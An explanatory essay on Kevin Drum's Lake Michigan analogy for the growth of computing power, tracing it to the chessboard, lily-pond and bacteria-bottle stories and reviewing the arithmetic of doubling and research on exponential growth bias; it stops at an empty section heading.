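# Why exponential growth deceives: the Lake Michigan analogy and its use in forecasting AI

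## What is the Lake Michigan analogy, and which older stories does it build on?

The Lake Michigan analogy is a thought experiment about the growth of computing power. Kevin Drum, an American political journalist, published it in the magazine *Mother Jones* in May 2013, in an article about robots and jobs. Drum asked readers to imagine filling an empty Lake Michigan, one of the Great Lakes of North America, by pouring in one fluid ounce of water (about 30 millilitres) in 1940 and then, every 18 months, twice as much as the time before. The lake looks empty for the first seventy years but is full fifteen years later. Drum thought computers were on the same course, and that machines as clever as people would arrive within a few decades, after a long period in which hardly anyone could see them coming.

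The story illustrates exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow this way. At 3% a year, €1,000 becomes €1,030 after one year and €1,060.90 after two, because in the second year the bank also pays interest on the first year's €30. By contrast, the water in a bath under a steadily running tap grows linearly, by the same number of litres each minute. An exponentially growing quantity always takes the same time to double, however large it gets. This doubling time is a little over 23 years for the savings account. A quantity that starts at *A* and has a doubling time *T* reaches *A* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after a time *t*, so ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion.

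### Drum's lake

*Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please don't fire us?* (Siegel, 2013), posted on the robotics site Robohub on 13 May, drew attention to Drum's article of the same name. The print version, in the May/June issue, was titled "Terminated", according to *Between here and paradise* (2017), a post by a blogger who had found the old magazine. Drum's article opens in 2040, when computers the size of a softball are smarter than human beings and robots do all the work. It then explains why anyone should believe this after some sixty years in which computers had shown little sign of intelligence. Drum argues that people think in straight lines and have no feel for doubling, and he uses the lake to give them one.

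*Kevin Drum’s Article about AI and Technology*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the passage at length. The first portion of water is one ounce, and each later portion is double the one before. The lake bed holds about a gallon by 1950, a little over 150 gallons by 1960, and some 16,000 by 1970, which Drum compared to a suburban swimming pool. After thirty years, someone standing on the shore would still see no difference. In 2000 there is perhaps a sheen on the lake floor, and in 2010 there are a few inches of water in places, which Drum wrote was still too little for a goldfish. The same doubling then makes the water about 40 feet deep by 2020 and fills the lake by 2025. These figures roughly match what the doubling rule gives.

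A mailing-list message signed Jed quotes Drum's reasons for each number. Engineers built the first programmable computer in about 1940, and the 18 months come from Moore's law. Drum picked Lake Michigan because its volume in fluid ounces is roughly the number of calculations a human brain performs in a second. One ounce of water thus stands for one calculation per second, and the full lake for a computer as powerful as a brain.

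Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory of Fairchild Semiconductor, published the first version in 1965 with a doubling time of one year, and lengthened it to two in 1975. Drum's 18 months comes from a popular version of the law about computing power in general. Computing power can be measured in several ways, so it matters which measure is doubling. *When Will AI Be Created?*, a reply to Drum and others from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, separated serial speed, which is how fast a processor carries out steps one after another, from the amount of computation that a dollar buys. Growth in serial speed had broken down in 2004, but computation per dollar was still growing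 in 2013.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.7 by 3.14. A petaflop is a speed of 10^15, or a million billion, of these operations per second. In *Your Brain = Lake Michigan*, Wood (2013), who interviewed Drum for the radio programme *Marketplace Tech*, reports that he put the brain at about 10 petaflops. By that figure, the largest computers had matched the brain's speed before Drum wrote about the lake. IBM's Sequoia, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, became the world's fastest computer in June 2012 at 16 petaflops, displacing a Japanese machine that ran at 10.5, according to KQED's *At 16 Petaflops, East Bay Supercomputer Named World's Fastest*. Wood understood the date of 2025 to apply to the average computer, which makes better sense of the story, although the story itself does not distinguish supercomputers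 from desktop computers.

The lake's volume also matches the brain's computing power only roughly. Lake Michigan holds about 4,900 cubic kilometres of water, or about 1.7 × 10^17 fluid ounces. At one calculation per second for each fluid ounce, that is about 170 petaflops, while the analogy puts the brain at about 10. Some readers misremembered the comparison itself. One blogger, writing in *Between here and paradise*, recalled the lake as standing for the number of neurons in the brain, but the brain has only about 100 billion neurons, less than a millionth of the number of fluid ounces in the lake.

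Drum used the lake to explain computing's past. In a passage reprinted in The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013), he wrote that computers had gone from a trillionth of the power of a brain to a billionth, then a millionth, then a thousandth. They had moved from ballistics to accounting, word processing and speech recognition, but nobody had seen this as progress toward a mind, since a thousandth of a brain is not much more than a hamster has. Each step is a thousandfold increase, which takes ten doublings, or fifteen years at Drum's pace. The last step, from a thousandth of a brain to a whole one, takes as long as each of the others, but it is the only one whose result people would notice.

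In his Mother Jones blog post *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?*, Drum admitted that the usual examples of progress in AI, such as driverless cars and Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, seemed like "weak tea". But he argued that the lake analogy would lead us to expect such modest results along the way, and that they showed how close AI was. However, a few inches of water are a sign of a full lake only if the pouring continues, which the analogy assumes. Drum did not claim to have proved his case, and wrote that he meant the article mainly as a provocation.

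The lake fills in 2025 but the intelligent machines come in 2040, so the analogy alone cannot have supplied the second date. The fifteen-year gap rests on Drum's judgement about software and everything else the analogy leaves out. Drum conceded that "raw speed isn't everything", a remark that ConservativeHome, a British political site, highlighted in its summary, but he did not dwell on it. Quartz's *Robots will take our jobs, but it’s hard to say when* counted at least ten paragraphs and an animation on Moore's law, against a single paragraph for four caveats, with one sentence on the difficulty of writing the software. Drum still concluded that true AI was very likely "within a couple of decades".

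Drum changed the dates when he retold the story in Mother Jones in 2017. He replaced the lake with a chart in petaflops, put the brain's computing power at 10 to 50 petaflops, and assumed that computing power doubles "every couple of years". In the earlier version the lake was full by 2025, but here 2025 is when progress first becomes visible, the equivalent of the first few inches of water. Computers reach a tenth of the brain's power about a decade later, and human-level AI arrives a decade after that, in about 2045. The longer doubling time and the higher estimate of the brain's power could explain part of the difference, but Drum did not reconcile the two timetables. He also wrote that the fastest computer of 2017 had about the power of a human brain and cost more than $100 million, so the chart must again show some cheaper kind of machine.

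People remembered the lake. The accompanying animation, in which the basin stays dry for most of the running time and then fills quickly, spread well beyond readers of political magazines. Kotaku Australia, a video game site, shared it with a joke about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

### The grains on the chessboard

Drum described the lake as his explanation of the "back half of the chessboard", an image he credited to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who writes about the future of technology. Kurzweil was using a story that is at least 750 years old.

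The oldest known record of the chessboard story is in a dictionary of the lives of eminent men that Ibn Khallikan, a scholar born in Iraq, began in 1256 and finished in 1274. Baron Mac Guckin de Slane's English translation, *Ibn Khallikan's biographical dictionary*, came out in Paris between 1842 and 1871. The arithmetic appears earlier than the tale, in the work of the tenth-century historian al-Masudi, who wrote that the Indians worked out a progression on the squares of the board.

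Ibn Khallikan told the story as a digression in his biography of Abu Bakr al-Suli, a chess player so strong that his name had become proverbial. *The Chessboard Of Sissah* (2023) retells it. An Indian, Sissah ibn Dahir, invented chess for King Shihram, who liked the game so much that he ordered boards for every temple and invited Sissah to name his reward. Sissah asked for one grain of wheat for the first square, two for the second, four for the third, doubling up to the sixty-fourth. The king laughed at how little he had asked for. He was annoyed when his officials told him they could not supply that much wheat, but delighted once they showed him the multiplication, and he told Sissah that the request was even more ingenious than the game. In Indiana Public Media's *The Ancient Riddle Of Geometric Increase* (2019), the king is wicked and Sissah designs the game to teach him to treat his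 subjects well, and in some later versions the inventor is beheaded.

Ibn Khallikan did not believe the number either, until an accountant in Alexandria showed him the calculation on paper. The accountant doubled his way to the sixteenth square, which has 32,768 grains, and treated that amount as a pint. He kept doubling, and changed to a larger measure whenever the figures became hard to picture. The twentieth square holds a peck, which is 16 pints. The fortieth holds 174,762 bushels, which he called a granary. The fiftieth holds 1,024 granaries, which he called a city. The sixty-fourth holds 16,384 cities, which he said was more than there are in the world.

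The calculation is sound. There are ten doublings from the fortieth square to the fiftieth, and 2^10 is 1,024. There are fourteen from the fiftieth to the sixty-fourth, and 2^14 is 16,384. The conversion to bushels works if a bushel holds 96 of the accountant's pints. An English bushel holds 64, so the English words presumably stand in for local measures. But the 16,384 cities hold only the wheat on the last square, 2^63 grains, and Sissah had asked for the wheat on all the squares. That total is 2^64 − 1, or 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains, almost exactly twice the amount on the last square. When portions double, as the grains and the ounces in Lake Michigan do, each new portion is one unit larger than all the earlier ones combined. For example, 1 + 2 + 4 is 7, and the next portion is 8.

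If each grain weighs 65 milligrams, the whole chessboard would hold about 1.2 trillion tonnes of wheat, more than 1,400 times the 2025/26 world harvest.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil divided the chessboard into two halves. The first 32 squares take about 4.3 billion grains, or 279 tonnes, which a king could supply. The thirty-third square alone takes one grain more than all of those combined, and the second half of the board takes more than four billion times as much as the first. Kurzweil estimated that computers had doubled in power about 32 times since the 1940s, which put the world of 1999 at the halfway line, with much larger increases still to come. Writers on business strategy now commonly use the phrase "second half of the chessboard" for the point at which an exponential trend starts to matter to a firm.

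Drum's lake is equivalent to a chessboard with 57 squares, since 56 doublings fit between 1940 and 2025. The change becomes noticeable later than it does on Kurzweil's chessboard. Halfway through the doublings, in 1982, the lake holds about four million gallons, too little to notice across a bed of roughly 58,000 square kilometres.

### The pond and the bottle

In the chessboard story, the total is the same whether Sissah counts out his squares in an afternoon or over a lifetime. Two stories from the 1970s make time matter and add a container that fills up.

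*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, used a computer model they had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model covered the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and the book argued that growth in all of these could not last long on a finite planet. To prepare readers for the model, the book told the chessboard story, with rice in place of wheat, and then a French riddle for children. A water lily on a pond doubles in size every day. Left alone, it will cover the pond in 30 days and choke the other life in the water. Because the plant looks small, the owner decides to leave it until it covers half the pond. The riddle asks which day that will be, and the answer is the 29th, which leaves the owner one day to save the pond.

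The lily covers half the pond on day 29, which leaves the owner one day to save it. It covers a quarter of the water on day 28, an eighth on day 27 and about 3% on day 25. On day 20, with two-thirds of the month gone, it covers about a thousandth. Meadows and colleagues used the chessboard story to show how fast doubling produces immense numbers, and the pond story to show how suddenly it reaches a fixed limit.

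Albert Bartlett, a physicist at the University of Colorado, told a faster version in lectures and in a 1978 paper on the energy crisis. In his version, bacteria divide once a minute. One bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is full at 12:00. It is therefore half full at 11:59 and only about 3% full at 11:55. Bartlett asked his audiences when they would first realise they were running out of room if they were bacteria in that bottle.

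Bartlett then supposed that, shortly before twelve, some of the bacteria go exploring and discover three more bottles, three times as much space as they had ever known. The first bottle is full at twelve, two are full at one minute past, and all four are full at two minutes past, so the discovery gives them only two more minutes. He was thinking of oil, and of the relief with which newspapers greet each new field. In general, multiplying the available space by 2^*k* adds *k* doubling times. Ten times the space gives the bacteria 3.3 more minutes, and a million times the space gives them twenty.

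This arithmetic helps Drum's argument because even a large error in the size of the lake shifts the forecast by relatively few years. If the brain needs 10 petaflops and the lake represents 170, his estimate was too high by a factor of 17. That is about four doublings, which moves the date by six years.

### Ceilings and targets

FlowingData, a site about data graphics, describes an animation by Hibai Unzueta based on a paper by Bartlett. A man stands in a tank while water rises around him at an exponential rate. For a long time the level hardly moves, and by the time he can be sure something is wrong, he has very little time left to act. Drum's image of Lake Michigan filling is almost the same, except that it ends with a finished job instead of a drowning.

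A ceiling is the amount beyond which a process cannot grow, because space, food, money or some other input runs out. The edge of the pond is a ceiling for the lily, and the glass of the bottle is a ceiling for the bacteria. A target is the amount at which somebody counts the process as complete. The power of a human brain is only a target for computers, since it does not prevent a machine from having more.

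| Story | What doubles | Doubling time | Number of doublings | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | grains on each square | none given | 63 | the king cannot pay |
| Lily pond | area of the lily | one day | about 30 | the lily chokes the pond |
| Bottle | number of bacteria | one minute | 60 | the bacteria run out of room |
| Lake Michigan | each portion of water | 18 months | 56 | the lake matches a brain |

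Drum's rule continues past 2025, but the image of a lake hides this because a full lake stays full and spills the rest. Under the rule, the portion added over the next eighteen months would be about as large as everything already in the basin. By 2040, after ten doublings, computers would have about a thousand times the power of the human brain, which the full lake represents. The curve passes the human level and is steeper there than at any earlier point. Drum's opening scene, with its softballs that are smarter than people, fits this reading.

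The chessboard story has a target, the sixty-fourth square, and a ceiling, the supply of wheat. Unfortunately for Sissah, the king reaches the ceiling first. Even if he owned the entire world harvest of 2025/26, about 842 million tonnes, he would run out partway through the fifty-fourth square, with ten still empty. Whoever hears the story learns how big the total would be, but nobody in it ever sees that much wheat. Drum took the doubling from the chessboard story but left out the limit on supply. His reader never has to ask where the next portion of water will come from, even though the last one must be about half of Lake Michigan.

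The stories also illustrate opposite mistakes. The owner of the pond sees a small plant and concludes that there is no danger, while the person at the lake sees a dry bed and concludes that the work is hopeless. Both judge the process by its current level rather than by how fast it multiplies and how many doublings remain. The pond and bottle stories are about how short the warning is, whereas the lake story is mainly about progress that nobody can see. Drum also meant the lake as a warning, since his article was about people losing their jobs and a society that would spend years denying it.

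The stories also differ in what causes the doubling, which affects how far anyone can trust the curve. Lilies and bacteria reproduce, so their growth needs no outside help as long as there is room. The portions of water in Drum's lake double only because the rule requires it, just as the grains double because a king promised they would. Computing power lies somewhere between the two. Faster computers help engineers design the next ones, but each doubling has also needed factories, money and new ideas that people might have failed to find.

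## Why does the lake look empty until just before it is full?

Under Drum's rule, the water in the lake doubles every eighteen months. Ten doublings take fifteen years, so a lake that is full in 2025 held less than a thousandth of that amount in 2010. That explains most of the illusion. The arithmetic also shows which parts of the story come from doubling itself and which come from Drum's choice of lake.

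### Adding up the portions

The portions are 1, 2, 4 and 8 ounces, and so on. The *n*th portion has doubled *n* − 1 times, so it is 2^(*n*−1) ounces. To find the running total *S* after *n* portions, write out the sum and then write twice the sum beneath it:

*S* = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n*−1)

2*S* = 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n*−1) + 2^*n*

Both lines contain the same terms, except for the 1 at the start of the first and the 2^*n* at the end of the second. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves *S* = 2^*n* − 1. The next portion is 2^*n*, so each portion is one more than the sum of all the earlier ones, as on the chessboard. Mathematicians call this kind of sum a geometric series.

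The result can sound alarming in the news. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that people had used more oil in the 1950s than in all earlier history, and had done so again in the 1960s. Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, pointed out that this follows from growth of 7% a year. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time, here ten years. In each doubling time, people use about as much as in all the years before. Likewise, if demand for electricity doubles in ten to twelve years, the industry must generate about as much in those years as in its whole history before then.

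The analogy also has a small flaw. One ounce stands for one calculation per second, so each new portion stands for the speed of a new computer. But the water in the lake is the running total of all the portions, and a computer built in 1970 does not have the speed of all its predecessors added to its own. Strictly, Drum should have compared the brain with the latest portion. The error is harmless because the running total is almost exactly twice the latest portion, so the latest portion reaches any given size one doubling time later. The running total passes the volume of Lake Michigan in July 2025, and a single portion reaches that volume in January 2027.

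The latest addition and the running total differ more if the doubling stops. If every portion after 2010 had been the same size as the one before, the lake would have kept rising, but computers would have stopped getting faster. This matters for the AI industry, which buys new chips while keeping its old ones. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the growth of AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. So two-thirds of that stock must have been new, twice as much as the industry had acquired in all earlier years.

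The ratio is different here because a year is longer than the doubling time. If additions grow by a factor *g* each period, the running total approaches *g*/(*g* − 1) times the latest addition, which is 2 for doubling and 1.5 for tripling. Growth in the additions has slowed. According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI also reports that it grew about sixfold in 2023. Even if spending on chips stopped growing, the stock would keep increasing for years.

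### Checking Drum's figures

The US Environmental Protection Agency's table *Physical Features of the Great Lakes* lists the lake's volume as 4,920 cubic kilometres, or about 2^57.2 US fluid ounces, and its area as 57,800 square kilometres. The first fifty-seven portions total 2^57 − 1 ounces, or 87% of the lake. The fifty-eighth, in July 2025, fills the lake, and much of it overflows.

The table below follows the rule literally, with the first ounce going in on 1 January 1940 and no water added between portions. Each depth is how deep the water would be if it spread evenly over a flat lake bed.

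| Start of year | Portions so far | Water in the lake | Share of the lake | Average depth | Drum's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 7 | 1 gallon | under 0.0000001% | under 1 nanometre | around a gallon |
| 1960 | 14 | 128 gallons | under 0.0000001% | under 1 nanometre | a bit more than 150 gallons |
| 1970 | 21 | 16,384 gallons | under 0.0000001% | 1 nanometre | 16,000 gallons |
| 2000 | 41 | 17 billion gallons | 0.0013% | 1 millimetre | perhaps a slight sheen |
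| 2010 | 47 | 1.1 trillion gallons | 0.085% | 7 centimetres | a few inches in places |
| 2020 | 54 | 141 trillion gallons | 11% | 9 metres (30 feet) | about 40 feet |
| 2025 | 57 | 1,126 trillion gallons | 87% | 74 metres (242 feet) | full |

Drum's figures are largely accurate. The swimming pool's worth of water in the lake by 1970 would form a film about four molecules thick if spread over the whole bed, so he was right that nobody would see any progress.

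The two clear discrepancies, in 1960 and 2020, have the same cause. Drum seems to have used a smooth curve, on which the water grows a little every day, instead of the steps his rule describes. A smooth curve drawn through the levels just after each portion matches the steps on those days and is higher in between. In January 1970 a portion has just gone in, so both methods give 16,384 gallons. In January 1960 and January 2020 the last portion went in six months earlier, and the smooth curve is 26% higher. It gives 161 gallons for 1960 and 38 feet for 2020, close to what Drum wrote. His figure for 1950 fits the steps better, since the smooth curve gives 1.6 gallons, but he may have been rounding. The two methods always differ by less than a factor of two. On the smooth curve the lake fills in the spring of 2024 instead of the summer of 2025.

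Lake Michigan's bed is uneven, with an average depth of 85 metres and a maximum of 282 metres, so the early water would collect in the hollows, out of sight of most of the shore. By 2020, however, the basin would hold about 530 cubic kilometres, more than Lake Erie.

### How long is left once the water shows

Suppose someone first notices the water when it makes up a fraction *v* of the lake. After *d* more doublings the fraction is *v* × 2^*d*, and the lake is full when this equals 1. The number of doublings left is therefore

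*d* = log2(1/*v*)

where log2 of a number is how many times one must double 1 to reach it. For example, log2(8) is 3. Multiplying *d* by the doubling time gives the time left.

If the water doubles every 18 months, a person who notices it when the lake is 10% full has 3.3 doublings left, or five years. Someone who notices at 1% has 6.6 doublings, or ten years, and someone who notices at 0.1% has ten doublings, or fifteen years, so each tenfold reduction in the amount a person can notice adds the same five years of warning.

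Drum's description of seventy years of nothing followed by fifteen years of filling counts the lake as empty until it is about 0.1% full, since it is 0.085% full at the start of 2010. The length of the filling period depends on that threshold and on the doubling time. An observer who counted anything under 1% as nothing would have seen an empty lake until about 2015 and then watched it fill in ten years.

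The rule also applies to Kurzweil's (2005) version of the pond story in *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the owner goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than 1% of the water. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, and he returns a few weeks later to a covered lake and dead fish. Bartlett found the same mistake in a letter to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado. The writer saw no problem with the town's growth because the valley still had fifteen times as much open land as developed land. One-sixteenth of the land was therefore in use, and four more doublings would fill the valley.

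Kurzweil's favourite real example is the Human Genome Project, which was due to take fifteen years to read all of human DNA. Fortune quotes him as saying that only 1% was complete after seven years, and that critics thought the goal impossible, although seven yearly doublings take 1% to 100%. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he adds that biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome. The two figures are consistent, because if output starts at one ten-thousandth a year and doubles annually, the running total is 1.27% after seven years and passes 100% in the fourteenth. But Kurzweil picked these round numbers to make a point, and they do not show that the laboratories' output really doubled so regularly.

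Someone who ignores the doubling and looks only at the current rate of pouring gets a wildly different date. The portion of January 2009 was about two cubic kilometres. At two cubic kilometres every eighteen months, the rest of Lake Michigan would take about 3,500 years to fill. Kurzweil calls this way of thinking the "intuitive linear" view, and he notes that a short stretch of an exponential curve does look like a straight line. An appendix to Bartlett's paper contains a formula that corrects the estimate. If a fixed amount *R* remains, the current rate of use is *r*, and that rate grows continuously by a fraction *k* each year, then the time until the running total reaches *R* is

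*t* = (1/*k*) × ln(*kR*/*r* + 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Bartlett meant it for oil and coal, but it works for water too. *R*/*r* is the 3,500 years of the simple estimate, and *k* is 0.46 for a doubling time of 18 months. The formula gives sixteen years from January 2009, which is 2025.

The lake looks empty for so long because it is so much larger than the first portion of water. That ratio determines the number of doublings needed to fill it, which for Lake Michigan is about 57. The last ten take the lake from a thousandth full to full, so it looks empty for about the first 47. A larger lake would add doublings only to that first period.

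The same rule would fill a suburban swimming pool by 1970. In January 1955 the pool would contain 16 gallons, a thousandth of its capacity, so its owner would see almost nothing for the first fifteen years and a full pool fifteen years later. The lake also takes fifteen years to go from a thousandth full to completely full, but it looks empty for seventy years first. Filling all five Great Lakes, which together hold 4.6 times as much as Lake Michigan, would take until the middle of 2028, and the extra three years would all pass before anyone noticed the water.

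In another version of the bottle story, from *Exponential Growth*, bacteria double every ten minutes and fill a jar in 24 hours. An hour before the end, the jar is only one sixty-fourth full, so nearly all of the day has passed with little to see. Bartlett's bottle is also one sixty-fourth full six doublings before the end. But no real container could look nearly empty for as long as the jar does, because 24 hours allows 144 doublings, and even a single bacterium would by then have more than 10^43 descendants, which would take up thousands of times the volume of the Earth.

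Someone standing on the shore in 2010 therefore can't tell how soon the lake will be full from how long it has been dry. To predict the date, they need to know the current level, the size of the lake and the doubling time, and a mistake in any of these changes the prediction.

The end is sudden only if the doubling time is short. The computer scientist Ed Felten makes a similar point in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A bank account that earns 1% a year takes about seventy years to double. At that rate, an account holding a thousandth of its owner's target would take about 700 years to reach it. Felten finds the speed of growth in computing power remarkable, but not the fact that it is exponential, because many things grow exponentially. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows by about 60% a year. Over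 fifty years it doubles 33 times, which is roughly a ten-billionfold increase.

### Two ways to draw the lake

How full the lake seems depends heavily on whether one uses a linear or a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on a linear scale represent equal amounts of water, while on a logarithmic scale they represent equal multiples, so going from one gallon to two takes up as much room as going from a billion gallons to two billion.

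On a linear chart 20 centimetres high, with a full lake at the top, the level in 2010 is less than a fifth of a millimetre above the bottom, about the thickness of the line. The level in 2020 is just over two centimetres up, and it rises the rest of the way in the last few years. On a logarithmic scale that starts at one ounce, every doubling raises the line by the same three and a half millimetres, so the curve becomes a straight line. The level in 2010 is more than 16 centimetres up, or 82% of the way.

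By 1982, halfway through the doublings, the line on the logarithmic chart is about halfway up, while the line on the linear chart has not visibly left the bottom. Both charts are accurate, though people find both kinds easy to misread. The linear chart shows how much water is in the lake, and the logarithmic chart shows how many of the doublings are complete. Which one is the better guide to AI depends on whether a machine's ability rises with the amount of computing power or with the number of times that power has doubled.

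In his Mother Jones blog post, Drum wrote that continuous growth can "look insignificant for a long time and then suddenly explode". Kurzweil calls the point where an exponential trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve". He marks it on a linear chart in *The Singularity Is Near* and writes that technology is just reaching it.

An exponential curve grows at a constant percentage rate, so any sharp bend it seems to have comes from the scale of the chart. The water in the lake grows by about 59% a year in both the 1950s and the 2010s. A linear chart of the water from 1940 to 1970, with a swimming pool's worth at the top, has almost the same shape as one from 1994 to 2024 with the 2024 level at the top. Both appear to show decades of little change followed by a sudden rise, but the rise on the first chart would be too small to see at the scale of the second.

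The technology writer Kevin Kelly used this argument against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post he published on The Technium twenty years ago. Kurzweil's singularity is a time, around 2045 by his estimate, when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life beyond recognition. Kelly replied that the near-vertical part of the curve on a chart with a linear scale appears at whatever date the chart ends, so Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 and concluded that the singularity had arrived. The post includes drawings by Philip Winston in which the steep part flattens each time he extends the curve by another ten years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the same effect in 2025, in a passage quoted by TechRadar, writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

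Kelly is right about a curve with no target, but Lake Michigan has a fixed size, so "noticeable" can be defined as a share of the lake. If people start to notice the water when the lake is 1% full, the knee comes in about 2015 however anyone draws the chart. The knee reflects the lake's size and the observer's eyesight, not a change in how the water is poured.

Drum encountered the problem of scales eight years before he thought of the lake. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he accepted Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent machines but objected to a chart in Kurzweil's book. The chart showed the gaps between major inventions shrinking from thousands of years to a few decades, and it stopped about thirty years before the present. Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week. He wrote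 that he was 46 and that forty years was a long time to wait for a singularity that, according to the chart, should already have been about to arrive.

Kurzweil replied by email that the chart had logarithmic scales on both axes and that nobody could validly extend it. On a logarithmic scale of years before the present, equal steps run from 100 years to 10 to 1 to a tenth, so the scale never reaches today, let alone the future. Kelly blurs this point in his post by treating such charts as the natural way to draw exponential growth. Exponential growth makes a straight line when the quantity has a logarithmic scale and time has an ordinary one. Kurzweil said that forecasters could extend that kind of line, provided they had first checked that the growth would not level off, which was why he had studied the amount of computation that matter and energy could support.

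## Do people really misjudge doubling?

Besides a claim about computers, Drum's Lake Michigan analogy relies on his view that people expect growth to be linear and therefore underestimate the effect of doubling. Psychologists had been testing this idea since the 1970s. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become. Researchers have found it in students, savers and people following news of an epidemic, but its size depends heavily on how they word the question, and it disappears with some wordings.

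### Continuing a series

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first known experiment on how people judge exponential growth in 1975. They showed people a pollution index for a few successive years, as numbers or as a graph, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value several years later. It was not unusual for two-thirds of a group to estimate less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

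Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, printed an index of this kind for readers to try. It starts at 3 in 1971 and rises to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years, growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year. At that rate it reaches 22,026 in 1980, which they expected many readers to find hard to believe.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes a pattern in the wrong answers. People multiplied by a constant factor each year, as they should, but the factor was far too small. If the true factor is e^*b*, where e is about 2.718, people used roughly e^(β*b*), and β was typically below 0.2. In the example, *b* is 1, so a person with a β of 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72. That person gets from 148 to about 400 in 1980, which is less than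 2% of the correct answer and lower than the 613 they would get by adding the last year's increase of 93 five more times.

Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing subjects more of the series did not improve their estimates, though it should have helped if their mistake was picking too small a factor. In three further experiments, published in 1979, they replaced the numbers with duckweed spreading over a pond, and people still underestimated the growth.

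Inverting the series worked much better. A country can report its population density as people per square kilometre, which rises, or as land per person, which falls. Timmers and Wagenaar's falling index goes from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, shrinking by the same factor of 2.7, and would reach 3 in 1980. Errors were much smaller with falling series, and about a quarter of the people who saw them as numbers met the experimenters' standard for a correct answer. This may be partly because a falling series leaves less room for error, since few people would guess a number below zero or above 403.

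Drum could have described his lake in the same way. At the start of 2000, Lake Michigan's capacity was about 76,000 times the volume of water in it. In 2010 it was about 1,200 times that volume, and in 2020 nine times. It is fairly easy to see from those three numbers that the lake will be full before 2030.

The best-known test question about doubling is a version of the French pond riddle. It comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, and the question is how long it takes to cover half. The right answer is 47 days. The tempting answer is 24, but by then the patch covers only about a seventeen-millionth of the lake.

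Nearly 3,500 people, mostly university students, took Frederick's three-question test. College and online groups typically average 0.5 to 1 correct answers, and groups at the most selective universities average 1.5 to 2. These averages do not show how many people miss the lily pad question, and the other two questions have nothing to do with growth. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly but that a moment's checking would rule out. Someone who says 24 may therefore understand doubling but not have stopped to think, whereas the pollution index is hard even for people who try.

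### A formula for the mistake

Economists became interested in the bias because compound interest is exponential. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, adapted Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula to savings and loans. Savings at interest rate *i* grow by a factor of (1 + *i*)^*t* over *t* years. A biased person expects a factor of (1 + *i*)^(β*t*) instead, with β between 0 and 1.

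In that formula a biased person is already wrong after one year, before any interest has earned interest. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, proposed one in which people get the first year right and go wrong only with compounding. Their parameter α measures a person's accuracy. It is 1 for someone who sees compounding correctly and 0 for someone who ignores it. If the person saves an amount *P* for *T* years at a constant rate *i*, they expect to end up with

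*P* × [(1 + α*i*)^*T* + (1 − α)*iT*]

The first term compounds at the reduced rate α*i*. The second is interest that the person assumes will earn no further interest.

Suppose someone puts $100 into an account that pays 10% a year for twenty years. With an α of 1, the second term disappears, the first is 1.1^20, and the person correctly expects $673. With an α of 0, they expect $300, which is the deposit plus twenty interest payments of $10. With an α of 0.53, the first term is 1.053^20, or 2.81, the second is 0.94, and they expect $375, a little over half the correct amount.

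The median α in Levy and Tasoff's experiment was 0.53. They put ten questions like this one to 569 American adults from a nationally representative panel and paid up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. Participants had a week and could use a calculator or ask a friend. Even so, a third had an α of exactly 0, and only 4% were completely accurate. About three-quarters gave the right answer when interest was paid just once, as Levy and Tasoff's formula predicts and the older one does not. Accuracy did not depend on education or age. Foltice and Langer (2015), in *Exponential Growth Bias Matters*, likewise found no significant difference between first-year students and those further into their degrees.

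The same formula gives an idea of how the lake might look to a biased observer. Doubling is growth of 100% per period, and after 56 doublings the latest portion of water is about 560 trillion gallons. A person with an α of 0.53 would expect about 170 million gallons, and a person with an α of 0 would expect 57 ounces. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Levy and Tasoff estimated α from questions about interest, but both people would expect Lake Michigan to look empty in 2025.

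### Debt, saving and overconfidence

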